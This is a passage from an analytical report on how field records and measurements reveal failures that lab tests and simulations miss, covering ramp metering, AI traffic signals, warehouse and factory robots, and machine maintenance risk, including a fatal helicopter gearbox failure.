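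This assumption can make gating look worse than it is. Suppose 100 of the 1,200 vehicles an hour in the example take another road while arrivals are heavy. The queue then peaks at 100 instead of 150, and the total wait falls from 75 to about 42 vehicle-hours. The 50 drivers who divert in that half hour add only 5 vehicle-hours if each spends six extra minutes on the road.

Drivers who leave the queue for the alternative road slow down everyone else on it. If that road is already busy, the delay they cause could exceed the 33 vehicle-hours saved in the queue, and it could occur outside the modelled area. Simulating a larger area would not reveal this delay if the simulated cars keep to fixed routes, because none of them would switch to the alternative road.

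Some simulations give cars a limited choice of route. In Yu and colleagues' grid, each car that turned took the path that was fastest when it entered, but it could not switch to a different gate. Riehl and colleagues leave route changes to future work.

Perimeter control is partly meant to encourage people to change their departure time or means of transport, but these changes have had less attention, as Dantsuji, Takayama and Fukuda (2022) point out in *Perimeter control in a mixed bimodal bathtub model*. In their mathematical model, identical commuters choose when to travel and whether to drive or take a flexible bus service that can pass the queue at the boundary. Skipping the queue may not persuade enough people to take the bus, partly because crowding makes it less attractive, and the city may also need to subsidise fares. Running more buses does not always reduce commuters' costs. A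 planner who expects drivers to switch to the bus would therefore need evidence from the city concerned.

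## Operating records of robots in warehouses and factories

A deployed robot handles items in whatever mix customers order, and its parts wear with use. Operating records can show how often it fails in service and sometimes reveal causes that nobody thought to test. However, operators choose which records to publish and rarely include a laboratory score for the same robot.

### Amazon's parcel-picking fleet

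One of the largest published records comes from Robin, Amazon's fleet of parcel-picking arms. During the evaluation by Li and colleagues, the fleet handled up to 5 million parcels a day and more than 200 million in total, with a reported success rate of 98%.

Li and colleagues also compared their learned model with hand-written rules for choosing the next pick. The rules start with uncovered parcels, then take the highest, and favour picks that use many suction cups near a parcel's centre. In a comparison of about 180,000 picks, the rule about uncovered parcels still applied, but the model made the remaining choices. In the fleet tests, with more than 1.1 million picks per method, the most successful version let the model choose the parcel too.

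| Test | Success with rules | Success with learned model | Reduction in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 180,000 picks | 95.02% | 96.20% | 23.7% |
| Fleet test, picks near the centre | 92.28% | 93.73% | 18.7% |
| Fleet test, picks anywhere on the parcel | 90.57% | 93.10% | 26.8% |

(For the smaller test, the paper lists 87,700 successes with the model. That must be a misprint for 86,700, because there were 3,427 failures in 90,127 picks.)

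Li and colleagues don't explain why the success rates differ so much between the tests. Robots in the smaller test could pick at random points up to 30 cm from a parcel's centre, which should have lowered their success rate, yet they succeeded more often than robots picking near the centre in the fleet test. Amazon's workcells differ in their arms, grippers and surroundings, so the tests may have covered different equipment or parcels. The tests may also have differed in which kinds of failure were counted.

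The definition of failure alone could make a difference this large. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* reports a million picks in test workcells with a method similar to Li and colleagues'. The robot failed to deliver the parcel on 2.23% of picks, which gives a success rate of about 98%. The software also found no feasible pick in 4.49% of cases, and the arm took several parcels at once in 0.84%. If the categories don't overlap, counting all three as failures lowers the success rate to about 92.4%. These success rates are close to the fleet's 98% and 92.28%, although that could be a coincidence.

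Comparing two methods within one test avoids most of these problems, because both worked under similar conditions. The gain of 1.45 percentage points in the fleet test would mean about 72,000 fewer failed picks on a day with 5 million picks. But Li and colleagues don't break the failures down by type of wrapping, so even 200 million picks don't show how often glossy or clear film caused a failure.

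### Wear that the model could not detect

Worn suction cups and other factors missing from the model's inputs caused a sizeable share of Robin's failed picks, although Li and colleagues don't say how large. A suction cup holds a parcel because the air pressure inside the cup is lower than outside. If the rim wears or tears, air leaks in and the cup may drop a parcel it could have held a month earlier. Robin's model would give the same chance of success both times. A laboratory test that started with new cups would include wear only if it ran long enough.

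The model's scores also suggest that its inputs leave out some causes of failure. Its best version had an AUROC of 0.848 on picks from anywhere on a parcel but only 0.758 on picks near the centre. Li and colleagues believe that causes outside the inputs account for a larger share of failures near the centre. Central picks probably avoid many of the mistakes the model can detect, such as placing a cup over the edge of a parcel, so the remaining failures are harder to predict.

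Li and colleagues plan to use the model to monitor the robots themselves. For example, if it predicts a 4% failure rate for one arm's next 1,000 picks, about 40 should fail, with a standard deviation of about 6. If 70 fail, chance is an unlikely explanation and a mechanic should inspect the gripper. A batch of unusually slippery bags could also cause the extra failures, so the inspection might find nothing wrong.

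Parcels and equipment also change over time, which can make a model out of date. On picks near the centre, a model trained on more recent data had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.725 for one trained on older data. On picks from anywhere on the parcel, the two did not clearly differ, at 0.802 and 0.807. The recent training set was also larger, at about 395,000 picks compared with 230,000, so the age of the data may not explain the whole improvement.

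Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* identifies the forearm as the most common point of hardware failure in a humanoid robot that loaded sheet metal at a BMW plant. Manufacturing Dive reports that an acidic compound ate through the seals protecting a robot at a customer of another company, Standard Bots. A longer laboratory test might have exposed the weak forearm, but it would have exposed the seal problem only if the test had included the acid.

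### Placing products on crowded shelves

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes another Amazon robot, which stores products in fabric shelves that already hold other items. Elastic bands across the front keep the items from falling out. One device pulls the bands aside. If there isn't enough room, the robot arm pushes the other items aside with a thin metal plank. It then feeds the new product in from a gripper with small conveyor belts.

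The robot has stowed more than 500,000 products in a working warehouse. Human observers classified the results of the latest 100,000 attempts:

| Result | All attempts | Product placed in free space | Other items pushed aside first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly stowed | 85.86% | 90.72% | 66.67% |
| Not stowed, but safely kept for another try | 9.31% | 5.68% | 23.66% |
| Dropped item, damage or other defect | 4.83% | 3.60% | 9.68% |

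The robot pushed other items aside in a fifth of its attempts, but those attempts accounted for two-fifths of the defects. Rigid items sometimes didn't move, and soft ones could fold around the plank and make the shelf wall hard to find. In one case, a clear plastic pack lay partly hidden below the lip of the shelf, and its uneven surface jammed the items the plank was pushing.

Most of the defects were dropped items, with 3,767 cases. The leading cause was a band that the robot had not moved fully out of the way, which could fling the product back out. A band was left in the way in only 4.8% of attempts, but this caused 19% of the drops. About 15% of those attempts therefore ended in a drop caused by the band, while the drop rate from all other causes was about 3%. The robot usually went ahead despite a badly placed band, because 60% of these attempts succeeded and most of the time had already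 been spent fetching the product. Hudson and colleagues say this practice has to change as Amazon uses more of the robots.

Damage was much rarer, at 244 cases. More than a quarter came from items hitting the floor, 14% from pushing books in badly and 10% from the gripper crushing light boxes. A test of 1,000 attempts would have produced two or three damaged items on average, with roughly a 79% chance of no crushed boxes. Large operating records are especially useful for finding causes this rare.

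Even this record covers only the products that reached the robot. People inspect each product first and remove those the robot shouldn't handle, such as liquids. Software then selects the product and the shelf, sometimes using options with a higher risk of failure to save time or gather training data. A more cautious version could have a higher success rate but store fewer products per hour. In March 2025, the robots stored an average of 224 products an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor.

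### Packing clear bags at a Siemens factory

In a trial published in May 2026, engineers at Siemens tried to automate one packing task at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to take from a pile a clear bag containing a manual and a cable, and fit it into the space beside a product in a cardboard box. Nothing could stick up, because the box had to close flat. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* describes how they adapted π0.5, a general-purpose model that uses camera images and a written instruction to control a robot's movements.

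The engineers started with a mock workcell in a laboratory, where they recorded about 900 demonstrations by controlling the robot remotely. A person would normally shake the bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit the space. Both movements were hard to demonstrate consistently by remote control, and the model had no memory to help it follow a repeated movement such as shaking. The engineers instead had one arm lift the bag so that gravity would settle the contents, and the other push any protruding parts into place.

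They then built a similar workcell in the factory and had about two weeks to train the model there. They recorded another 2,535 episodes, about ten hours of data. The first 693 used small piles of easy-to-grasp bags whose contents had already settled. In the next 199, the robot sometimes had to move a bag before grasping it. Another 1,401 used full piles of bags whose contents were scattered, as in normal production. The remaining 242 showed how to recover from mistakes, such as picking up several bags. The model had to succeed at least 70% of the time before the engineers went on to the next round.

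Even in the factory, the engineers used light panels to control the lighting and fixtures to hold the box and bin in place. The trial therefore couldn't show how the robot would perform with sunlight coming through a window or a box that had shifted on the table.

For the final tests, the robot emptied three bins, each with 30 randomly placed bags. The contents had already settled in the first bin but not in the other two. The engineers classified the failures from the second and third bins:

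| Error | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Bag contents left on top of the product | 65% |
| Several bags grasped at once | 23% |
| Bag not fully inserted | 15% |
| Poor or failed grasp | 15% |

The percentages total more than 100% because some attempts included several errors. Confusion between the edges of clear bags caused the multiple grasps. The most common problem came later in the task. The model sometimes missed small parts under the manual, and a cable's hook could catch on the manual and keep the arm from pushing the contents down.

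The engineers write that the final success rate fell short of their expectations, but they don't publish it. The percentages they give would fit 13 failures in each of the two bins, since they include 23% (three in 13) and 7.7% (one in 13). That would mean 26 failures in 60 attempts and a success rate of about 57%. Six of the 26 failures would then have involved several bags, which is too few to estimate their share precisely (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 44%).

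The engineers assigned the categories afterwards from short descriptions of what had gone wrong, and the categories don't always identify the original cause. For example, a poor grasp could leave a bag only partly inserted. The engineers attribute many failures to cameras that had a poor view of the objects, so a count of causes instead of visible errors might rank the cameras first.

### Fresh labels and selected results

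Ultra Robotics, a company in Brooklyn, tested a parcel-sorting robot for about two weeks before installing it at a customer's site. Its co-founder Oliver Ortlieb said that "everything was perfect", according to Manufacturing Dive's report on a panel in June 2026. When the robot reached for its first parcel in service, its suction gripper tore off the shipping label. The labels in the laboratory had been on their boxes for two to four weeks, but the customer's labels were fresh and hadn't yet stuck firmly.

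The laboratory had effectively fixed the age of the labels. A single newly labelled box might have revealed the problem.

Fauna Robotics, another company on the panel, had taught its robots to get up from the floor. This mostly worked on several surfaces, but a rough office carpet interfered with their movements. Fauna then bought a range of carpets to find out which caused trouble. Accounts like these identify conditions worth testing, but they don't show how often those conditions cause failures elsewhere.

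Companies also publish good results, and readers need to know how those results were selected. Physical Intelligence, which develops robot models, published Ultra's account of a packing robot that worked a full shift at a customer's site with 96.4% autonomy. One shift can't show how much performance varies from day to day, especially if the company chose it from many. Autonomy also differs from success, because a robot can pack an order badly without asking for help.

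Nomagic, another maker of warehouse robots, claims that a new model roughly halved the number of times its robots at Brack.Alltron, a Swiss online retailer, needed help because of their own errors (Fortune, 2026). A large improvement is plausible because Nomagic aimed the model at the most common situations in which robots got stuck. The number of interventions this saves staff depends on the starting rate, since a fall from 10% to 5% saves ten times as many as a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

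Figure reports that its robot at BMW ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. The company's targets were to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles in each shift and to need no human intervention. Figure doesn't say whether the robot met these targets, as Assembly Magazine also points out. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is about 30,000 cycles, so a 99% success rate would still allow about 300 cycles with a loading error. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* gives similar totals, but they don't measure how many parts the robot placed badly.

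### Comparing laboratory and service results

A robot with a low success rate in service may have performed just as badly in the laboratory, so the low rate alone doesn't prove that laboratory tests missed something. Siemens gives no success rate for its mock workcell. In Amazon's test workcells, the older method delivered parcels on about 98% of picks, the same rate that Li and colleagues report for the fleet. However, these results come from different studies, and the test workcells already resembled a fulfilment centre, so the comparison doesn't show how well a simpler laboratory test would have predicted the fleet's performance.

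Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, describe a model that ranks picks of loose products instead of parcels. On recorded picks from a working system, it raised the AUROC from about 0.87 to 0.91. After a week in service and about 17,000 attempts, they estimated it could reduce dropped items by 41% and mispicks by 38%, but picks of several items at once by only 2%.

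No one could have predicted these differences from the AUROC, because it treats all failures alike. The differences matter in a warehouse, where an item left in its container may need only another attempt, while a dropped one may need a person to retrieve it. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of each type of failure, so it's hard to judge how much chance affected the estimates.

A direct comparison would use the same robot, software and definition of failure in the laboratory and in service. A company would need about 3,800 independent picks in each place to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 98% to 97%, at the usual 5% significance level. At one pick every ten seconds, each set would take about 11 hours. The company would also need to record each item's wrapping and the condition of the suction cups to find out why the rates differed.

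## Field measurements of traffic control

Field studies of traffic signals cover only the roads, hours and travellers that researchers choose to count. They can miss a queue on a street without a counter, just as a simulation can miss one beyond the edge of its map. A test in Minnesota in 2000 is especially useful because researchers measured traffic on both sides of the signals.

### The Minnesota shutdown

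A ramp meter is a traffic signal on the slip road to a motorway. It spaces out the cars that join, which keeps the motorway moving but can create a queue on the ramp. The Minneapolis–St Paul area had about 430 ramp meters in 2000. Some residents doubted that they worked, so the state legislature ordered a shutdown to find out. Cambridge Systematics, the consultancy that led the study, published the results in *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001).

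The researchers collected data for five weeks with the meters on. The state then switched off every meter on 16 October, and the researchers gave drivers a week to adjust before collecting data until 17 November. They concentrated on weekday peak periods in four motorway corridors. Detectors in the road counted vehicles, and staff timed journeys by driving at the typical speed of traffic. At least two observers at each ramp recorded when cars entered and left the queue, according to Cambridge Systematics.

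The table gives averages for the corridors, except for the crashes, which cover all metered motorways at peak times.

| Measure | Meters on | Meters off |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway speed | 53.5 mph | 46.1 mph |
| Time to drive the corridor | 10.8 min | 13.2 min |
| Motorway vehicles per peak period | 14,442 | 13,168 |
| Time on the ramp | 2.6 min | 0.3 min |
| Crashes | 261 | 476 |

### Time saved and lost

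With the ramp meters on, drivers in an average corridor saved about 590 hours on the motorway in each peak period but spent an extra 516 hours on the ramps. The net saving was about 73 hours, so a study of the motorway alone would have reported eight times the benefit. If each car had waited about 20 seconds longer on the ramp, there would have been no net saving.

Metering saved time in four of the eight combinations of direction and peak period and lost time in the other four. The same calculation, applied to the individual figures from Cambridge Systematics, gives a net saving of about 600 hours for southbound traffic on I-35E in the morning but a net loss of about 300 hours for westbound traffic on I-94 in the afternoon. Across the whole region, the researchers estimated a saving of 25,121 hours a year, or only about 100 hours per working day.

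They still valued the annual benefits at $40 million, about five times the cost of the region's entire congestion-management system. Fewer crashes accounted for $18.2 million and fewer unexpected delays for $25.4 million. An estimated $8 million in extra fuel partly offset these benefits.

The estimated saving in unexpected delay, 2.6 million hours a year, is about 100 times the saving in average travel time and is hard to reconcile with the corridor averages. With metering, travel time varied less on the motorway (its standard deviation was 1.90 minutes lower) but more on the ramps (1.85 minutes higher), so the changes nearly cancel. The estimate may not fully subtract the added variation on the ramps.

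Metering also benefited some travellers at the expense of others. Only 54% of peak-period travellers in the corridors routinely encountered a working meter. Others joined the motorway beyond the metered area or used bypass lanes for shared cars, so they could travel faster without queueing. Levinson and Zhang (2004), in *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters*, found that metering on Highway 169 helped people travelling more than three exits but hurt those making shorter trips. They also found that metering may not reduce total travel time once ramp delays are included, which fits the small net saving in the official study.

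### Traffic on other streets

Each motorway corridor carried about 1,275 fewer vehicles per peak period when the ramp meters were off. Cambridge Systematics suggests that most of the missing drivers travelled at other times or used local streets outside the study. Some may have stayed at home.

The researchers counted traffic on several main roads parallel to the motorways and found almost no change on average, but much larger changes on individual roads. Morning traffic on southbound Edgerton Street rose by 25%. On Marshall Avenue, eastbound afternoon traffic rose by 40%, while westbound morning traffic fell by 40%. Some of this may have been ordinary variation, but the near-zero average doesn't rule out effects on individual streets.

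Leaving roads out of an evaluation can also make a traffic scheme look worse than it is. Congestion reportedly increased on some unmetered motorways during the metering shutdown, but the estimate of metering's benefits excluded this.

The field data covered buses but not cyclists or pedestrians. Ridership on 18 bus routes rose by 1.1%, well within normal seasonal variation. Longer express routes had more trouble running on time.

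Navigation apps can cause a similar displacement by sending drivers through residential streets. Residents may notice the extra traffic, but they can't tell how many drivers were following an app and how many already knew the shortcut. Traffic counts can measure the increase, but finding its cause also requires data on the routes the app recommended. Models can estimate an app's effect, but the estimate depends on how many drivers are assumed to follow its advice. Neither the Minnesota study nor the recent signal projects described below measured how much traffic apps add to residential streets.

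Complaints can still reveal a problem that an average hides. Most Minnesota drivers reported ramp waits of five to six minutes, which was about twice the measured average for the whole peak period but close to the measured wait in the busiest hour.

### Why before-and-after comparisons can mislead

Crashes in Minnesota normally increase in late autumn as the days shorten and the weather worsens. In 1998 and 1999, the average number rose from 236 to 341 between the periods that matched the two halves of the study. The researchers used this to estimate how many crashes to expect in 2000 if the meters had stayed on:

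$$261 \times \frac{341}{236} \approx 377$$

The actual number was 476, about 26% higher. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 4% to 53%. The shutdown therefore probably increased crashes, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The calculation also assumes that the weather followed a similar pattern in all three years.

Ramp metering can also change demand. In *Estimation of Demand Response to Ramp Metering*, Zhang and Levinson found that meters encouraged people to postpone short non-work trips until the meters were off. The two halves of the study therefore covered somewhat different trips, and the measured ramp delay didn't include the inconvenience of postponing a trip.

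Drivers also need time to find new routes and departure times. In *Traffic Equilibration*, Levinson and Sheikh used the shutdown to study how long this takes, because that determines how long such a test should last. Bus operators thought the shutdown was too short to reveal long-term effects, such as passengers switching to cars because drivers no longer had to queue on the ramps.

The state switched off all the meters at once, so the researchers had no unaffected area for comparison. They could use earlier years to adjust the crash figures, but this adjustment could not account for anything unusual about autumn 2000.

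A follow-up study shows how easily comparisons between years can go wrong. The state had switched the meters back on in December 2000 with less restrictive settings. Cambridge Systematics' *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* reports that by September 2001 the meters in the study area had no queues and the average motorway speed was about 40 mph. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002), a summary of the follow-up, gives a decrease of only 5% to 10% from the speed with the original metering. The decrease seems to be 25% if the 40 mph average is compared with the earlier study's figure, but the earlier study and the follow-up covered different stretches of road. The attacks of 11 September may also have affected travel during the measurements, which ran from 10 to 28 September 2001.

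### Recent results for adaptive signals

Adaptive signals use cameras or other sensors to adjust their timing to current traffic. An engineer in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* says that only about 4% to 5% of US signals work this way. Most of the recent results come from public bodies that operate the systems or companies that supply them.

Israel's state-owned transport infrastructure company has installed about 170 AI-based adaptive signals. Globes' *The solution for Israel's jammed roads*, published in August 2026, reports that the company measured an average saving of 25 seconds per vehicle at 25 junctions. The cameras measure queues up to 100 m from each junction, or about 14 cars per lane at 7 m per car. If the system has no other source of data, it can't measure the full length of a longer queue.

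Eitan Silberstein, an official at the company, told Globes that saving a driver 30 seconds at one junction achieves nothing if it delays the driver at the next. The company hopes to avoid this by making whole routes adaptive. Time savings at separate junctions don't show how often these delays occur.

Inc. Russia reports a claim by the transport authority in Tees Valley, England, that an AI system reduced delays by 5,000 hours over 12 months at six congested junctions. That is about 2.3 hours per junction per day. The saving at one of the Israeli junctions is reportedly 771 hours a day, more than 300 times as much. Differences in traffic alone probably can't explain the gap, so the two organisations may have measured different things. The Tees Valley system also draws on data from 196 sets of signals, so results from six junctions provide little evidence about delays in the rest of the network.

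Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports on AI signals at 19 junctions. At 13 of them, speeds rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%. The article doesn't explain how the comparison was made or give results for the other six. The system detects pedestrians as well as vehicles, but the published results cover only traffic speed and congestion.

San José uses AI to give buses priority at signals, and the city says this has made its bus routes 20% faster, according to Fast Company's *San Jose just made its buses 20% faster*. A bus may carry dozens of people, so a small delay to other vehicles could be worthwhile. Estimating the net effect would also require counting passengers and measuring delays on side streets.

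None of these projects uses perimeter control, so their results don't test the gains that simulations predict for it.

### Google's Green Light

Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to recommend changes to signal timings, and city engineers decide whether to make them. Boston kept one light green seven seconds longer and another nearby three seconds longer, according to Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025). That article reports at least 60 updated locations. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports a total of more than 100 junctions in 20 neighbourhoods.

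The City of Boston cites early figures for Google's Green Light that show "a potential for up to 30% reduction in stops" and up to 10% lower emissions. Both are upper estimates, not averages. Veja's *Google leva IA aos semáforos de São Paulo para tentar reduzir trânsito* reports that Green Light cut fuel use by an estimated 9% at 83 junctions in Brazil before it started in São Paulo. No independent before-and-after study of Green Light seems to have been published.

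Google Research's *Green Light* aims to reduce vehicle emissions. Accelerating after a stop produces much of the pollution at junctions, so it makes sense to reduce stops. But a 10-second wait and a 90-second wait each count as one stop, so fewer stops don't necessarily mean less waiting.

A longer green for one road also takes time from other road users unless the whole signal cycle gets longer. Suppose pedestrians face a red light for $R$ seconds in a cycle of $C$ seconds and arrive at a steady rate. Their average wait, including those who arrive on green, is

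$$\frac{R^2}{2C}$$

In a 90-second cycle, increasing the pedestrian red light from 60 to 67 seconds would raise pedestrians' average wait from 20 to about 25 seconds. Vehicle data from Google Maps wouldn't include that delay.

Engineers can reject an AI system's recommendation. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* explains that Boston's engineers review each proposal and can consider trade-offs that the system doesn't. They can also catch mistakes about the order of the signals, which the system infers from vehicle movements. These checks may prevent harm, but they don't measure what happens to pedestrians or side streets after a change.

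Better Cities Project describes a similar effort in Birmingham, Michigan, where University of Michigan researchers used data from General Motors vehicles to reassess 34 traffic signals. It reports significant improvements in peak-period traffic flow.

### Measuring displaced traffic

None of these studies directly confirms that an optimisation platform created a lasting queue outside its model. The Minnesota study measured queues that ramp meters caused, but the meters' operators already knew about those queues. The recent results don't rule out displaced queues, because most of them cover only the junctions or routes that the new system controlled.

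Choosing the worst junctions for a trial can also exaggerate the benefit. If nearby roadworks made a junction unusually congested last month, traffic there will probably improve once they finish, even if nobody changes the signals.

Comparing the trial junctions with similar ones elsewhere helps to correct for this and for changes in demand. Suppose the average delay falls from 60 to 50 seconds at junctions with new signals. At comparison junctions with equally bad traffic, it falls from 58 to 52 seconds because the school holidays have begun. The estimated effect of the signals is

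$$(50-60)-(52-58) = -4 \text{ seconds}$$

The comparison junctions have to be far enough away that the new signals don't affect them. If displaced traffic added five seconds to their average delay, that average would fall only to 57 seconds, and the new signals would seem to save nine seconds instead of four.

Engineers can instead switch the new timings on and off in randomly chosen weeks. Unlike the single switch in Minnesota, repeated switching reduces the influence of seasons and unusual events on the results. However, a week may be too short for drivers to change their habits, and after a switch some may keep using the routes they chose the week before.

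Neither design detects queues on unmonitored streets. Researchers can count vehicles on every road that crosses a line around the area, including residential streets, and measure queues well beyond the controlled junctions. Following whole journeys would also show whether drivers who save time at one junction lose it elsewhere. Researchers would have to measure delays to bus passengers, cyclists and pedestrians separately, because vehicle data would miss them.

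Vancouver's Green Light pilot began on 17 July 2026 and will run until the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*. The pilot is long enough to compare the same months in different years. If the city also measures traffic on surrounding streets and at similar junctions elsewhere, it could find out whether the new timings reduce delays or just move them to other streets.

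## Safety functions that depend on a monitored machine

Adding vibration sensors to a pump won't show what else relies on it, whereas a city can look for displaced traffic by putting counters on more streets. A vibration model can at best estimate the probability of a failure, but risk also depends on the consequences.

The simplest way to combine the probability of a failure with the loss it would cause is to multiply them, which gives the *expected loss*. Suppose a plant has a worn conveyor motor and a cooling pump in better condition.

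| Machine | Chance of failure this month | Loss if it fails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveyor motor | 10% | 2 units | 0.2 |
| Cooling pump | 2% | 100 units | 2.0 |

Ranking by vibration puts the motor first, but ranking by expected loss puts the pump first by a factor of ten. The plant can get the order right without a precise figure for the loss from a pump failure. The motor is five times as likely to fail, so the pump comes first if its failure causes more than five times the loss of a motor failure (here, more than 10 units).

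A more accurate vibration model would not change this, since the example already assumes that both probabilities are correct. Many models don't give correct probabilities. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have an excellent AUROC without its scores matching probabilities. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 might correspond to probabilities of 10% and 2%, or 10% and 9%, and the expected losses in those two cases would be very different.

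Expected loss treats a 2% chance of losing 100 units as equal to a certain loss of 2 units, although a company that could easily absorb a loss of 2 might not survive a loss of 100. It also requires measuring stopped production and injuries to people in the same unit. For the worst outcomes, regulators often limit the probability of the outcome instead.

### Two pumps with a shared cause of failure

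A plant that needs cooling for an emergency shutdown would normally have a standby pump. If each pump fails independently with probability 2%, the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%. If the plant loses 100 units only when both fail, the expected loss falls to 0.04 units, and the motor moves back to the top of the list.

But the pumps may share an electricity supply, a batch of contaminated oil or a mechanic who fits both seals the wrong way round. A failure of several components from one such cause is a *common-cause failure*. In a simple model, a fraction $\beta$ of each pump's failures come from causes that disable both. If each pump fails with probability $q$, then

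$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta q + \bigl[(1-\beta)q\bigr]^2$$

With $q$ = 2% and $\beta$ = 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.2% and independent failures 0.03%, for a total of about 0.23%. That is nearly six times the figure for independent pumps. The expected loss is now 0.23, slightly more than the motor's 0.2. If $\beta$ were below about 0.08, the motor would rank first.

A separate monitor on each pump can correctly report 2% without giving any information about $\beta$. Software that multiplies the two figures assumes that $\beta$ is zero. If better monitoring of each pump's own wear halved the independent failures, the chance of losing both pumps would fall only from 0.23% to 0.21%.

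The plant's own records are unlikely to show whether the pumps fail independently. With these figures, both pumps would fail in the same month about once in 36 years, compared with about once in 200 years if their failures were independent. Even with the shared cause, the plant would have about a 76% chance of going ten years without a joint failure.

A machine's criticality can also change quickly. When the standby pump is out for repair, the plant loses its cooling if the running pump fails, though the running pump may vibrate exactly as it did before. The expected loss is 2.0 for a month without the standby and about 0.2 for three days, as much as the motor's expected loss for a month.

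### Types of dependence between machines

Maintenance researchers have studied many of these interactions. *Hypotheses in Opportunistic Maintenance Modeling* (Equeter, Do and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 papers on using one repair or stoppage as an opportunity to do other work. It finds no standard definitions, but sorts the dependencies into six classes, four of which matter most for the pumps.

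*Stochastic dependence* means that the state of one component affects how others fail. Common-cause failure is one form. In another, one component's failure directly causes another's. Components can also share a load, so that when one fails, the rest wear out faster. If the two pumps normally run together at half capacity, a 2% estimate from that period may be too low for a pump that has to do all the work. In the most recent form in the review, one component's wear speeds up or slows down another's, even though neither has failed.

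*Structural dependence* means that work on one component requires work on another or affects the other's condition. Some papers also use the term when the failure or repair of one component forces others to stop. For example, a mechanic replacing a seal on one pump may have to close a valve that also supplies a second pump.

*Economic dependence* means that doing jobs together costs less, or sometimes more, than doing them separately. *Resource dependence* means that several jobs need the same technician, tool or spare part. If the plant has one spare seal and both pumps need it, the vibration scores can't determine which pump should get it without information about what each one does. (The other two classes are the distance between sites and human error.)

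These dependencies can favour conflicting maintenance plans. Suppose it costs 0.5 units to open the pump room and 1 unit to service each pump. Servicing both pumps in one visit costs 2.5 units, compared with 3 units for separate visits, so economic dependence favours one visit. But the same mechanic could then make the same mistake on both pumps. If losing both pumps cost 100 units and the single visit raised the chance of that loss by one percentage point, the expected loss would rise by 1 unit, twice the saving.

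Equeter and colleagues found that most of the models are designed to minimise maintenance costs. Such a model accounts for the emergency shutdown only if somebody has entered its loss as a cost.

### Combining prognosis with a model of the plant

*Supporting group maintenance through prognostics-enhanced dynamic dependability prediction*, by Aizpurua, Catterson and colleagues, describes one method of including these effects. Before the plant starts operating, engineers draw a dynamic fault tree. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that would stop the whole system, and a dynamic one also represents the order of events, such as a standby pump starting when the main one fails. Separately, the engineers build models that predict each machine's remaining useful life from its monitoring data.

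During operation, software converts each machine's predicted remaining life into a failure rate. In the simplest version, the rate is one divided by the remaining life, so a pump with 50 months left would have a rate of 0.02 a month, or about a 2% chance of failing in the next month. The software uses these rates in the model of the whole system to calculate how much each machine contributes to the risk of system failure, then sorts the machines into critical and non-critical groups. The plant maintains critical machines according to their predicted condition and repairs non-critical ones in batches after they fail.

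The software repeats this as new data arrive, so a machine can change groups while its own condition stays the same. Aizpurua and colleagues give the example of a system with two parallel channels, where the equipment in one becomes more critical when the other fails. They argue that fault trees that don't include the order of events can't represent this well. Of the ten earlier methods they list for grouping repairs under a regularly updated plan, only one included stochastic dependence.

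The paper illustrates the method on an electricity substation. The method should work better than ranking machines by vibration wherever the system model is right, but that condition is hard to meet. The conversion to a failure rate also assumes that failure is equally likely at any time, so a bearing expected to last 50 months is given a 2% chance of failing each month. If the bearing will almost certainly last about 50 months, its chance of failing this month is much lower than 2%, and its chance near the end is much higher.

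The choice of machines for prognosis also depends on whether they have degradation equations or records of earlier failures. A pump that a plant never allows to fail may have neither, so the most critical machine could lack a prediction. The fault tree, like a written operational design domain, contains only the shared causes and consequences that somebody thought to include.

### The loss of a helicopter off Scotland

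On 1 April 2009, the main rotor came off a Super Puma AS332 L2 helicopter carrying 14 passengers and two crew from a North Sea oil platform to Aberdeen, and everyone aboard died. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), the official British investigation, traced the accident to a single gear.

The main gearbox connects the fast-turning engines to the much slower rotor. In its final stage, eight planet gears roll around the inside of a fixed ring gear. Each planet gear turns on its own bearing, and the inside of the gear forms the bearing's outer race. A fatigue crack, which grows a little with each repeated load, spread through one of these gears until the gear broke. A fragment jammed between the other planet gears and the ring gear and burst the gearbox case. The rotor separated about 20 seconds after the crew's first warning,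 which was for low oil pressure.

The helicopter had 18 accelerometers, one of which was meant to monitor both planet-gear stages. Software calculated 98 indicators of the condition of the gears and bearings in these stages. Only 18 of the indicators had alert limits, and none of those was for a bearing. Some bearing indicators were also invalid because the software used the wrong ratios to calculate how fast the parts turned and took its readings for the first-stage bearings from a sensor on a different gearbox.

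Better alert limits probably wouldn't have been enough. After the accident, the manufacturer's specialists calculated extra indicators from the raw signal and found two that had been rising. They concluded that the trends suggested general wear of the ring gears, and that they would not have recommended any maintenance in response. Jarvis and Sleight also had GE Aviation reanalyse the data with a newer method, which looks for departures from a model of normal vibration built from a fleet of gearboxes. The reanalysis found no sign of the failing gear, although it had to use the same flawed bearing indicators.

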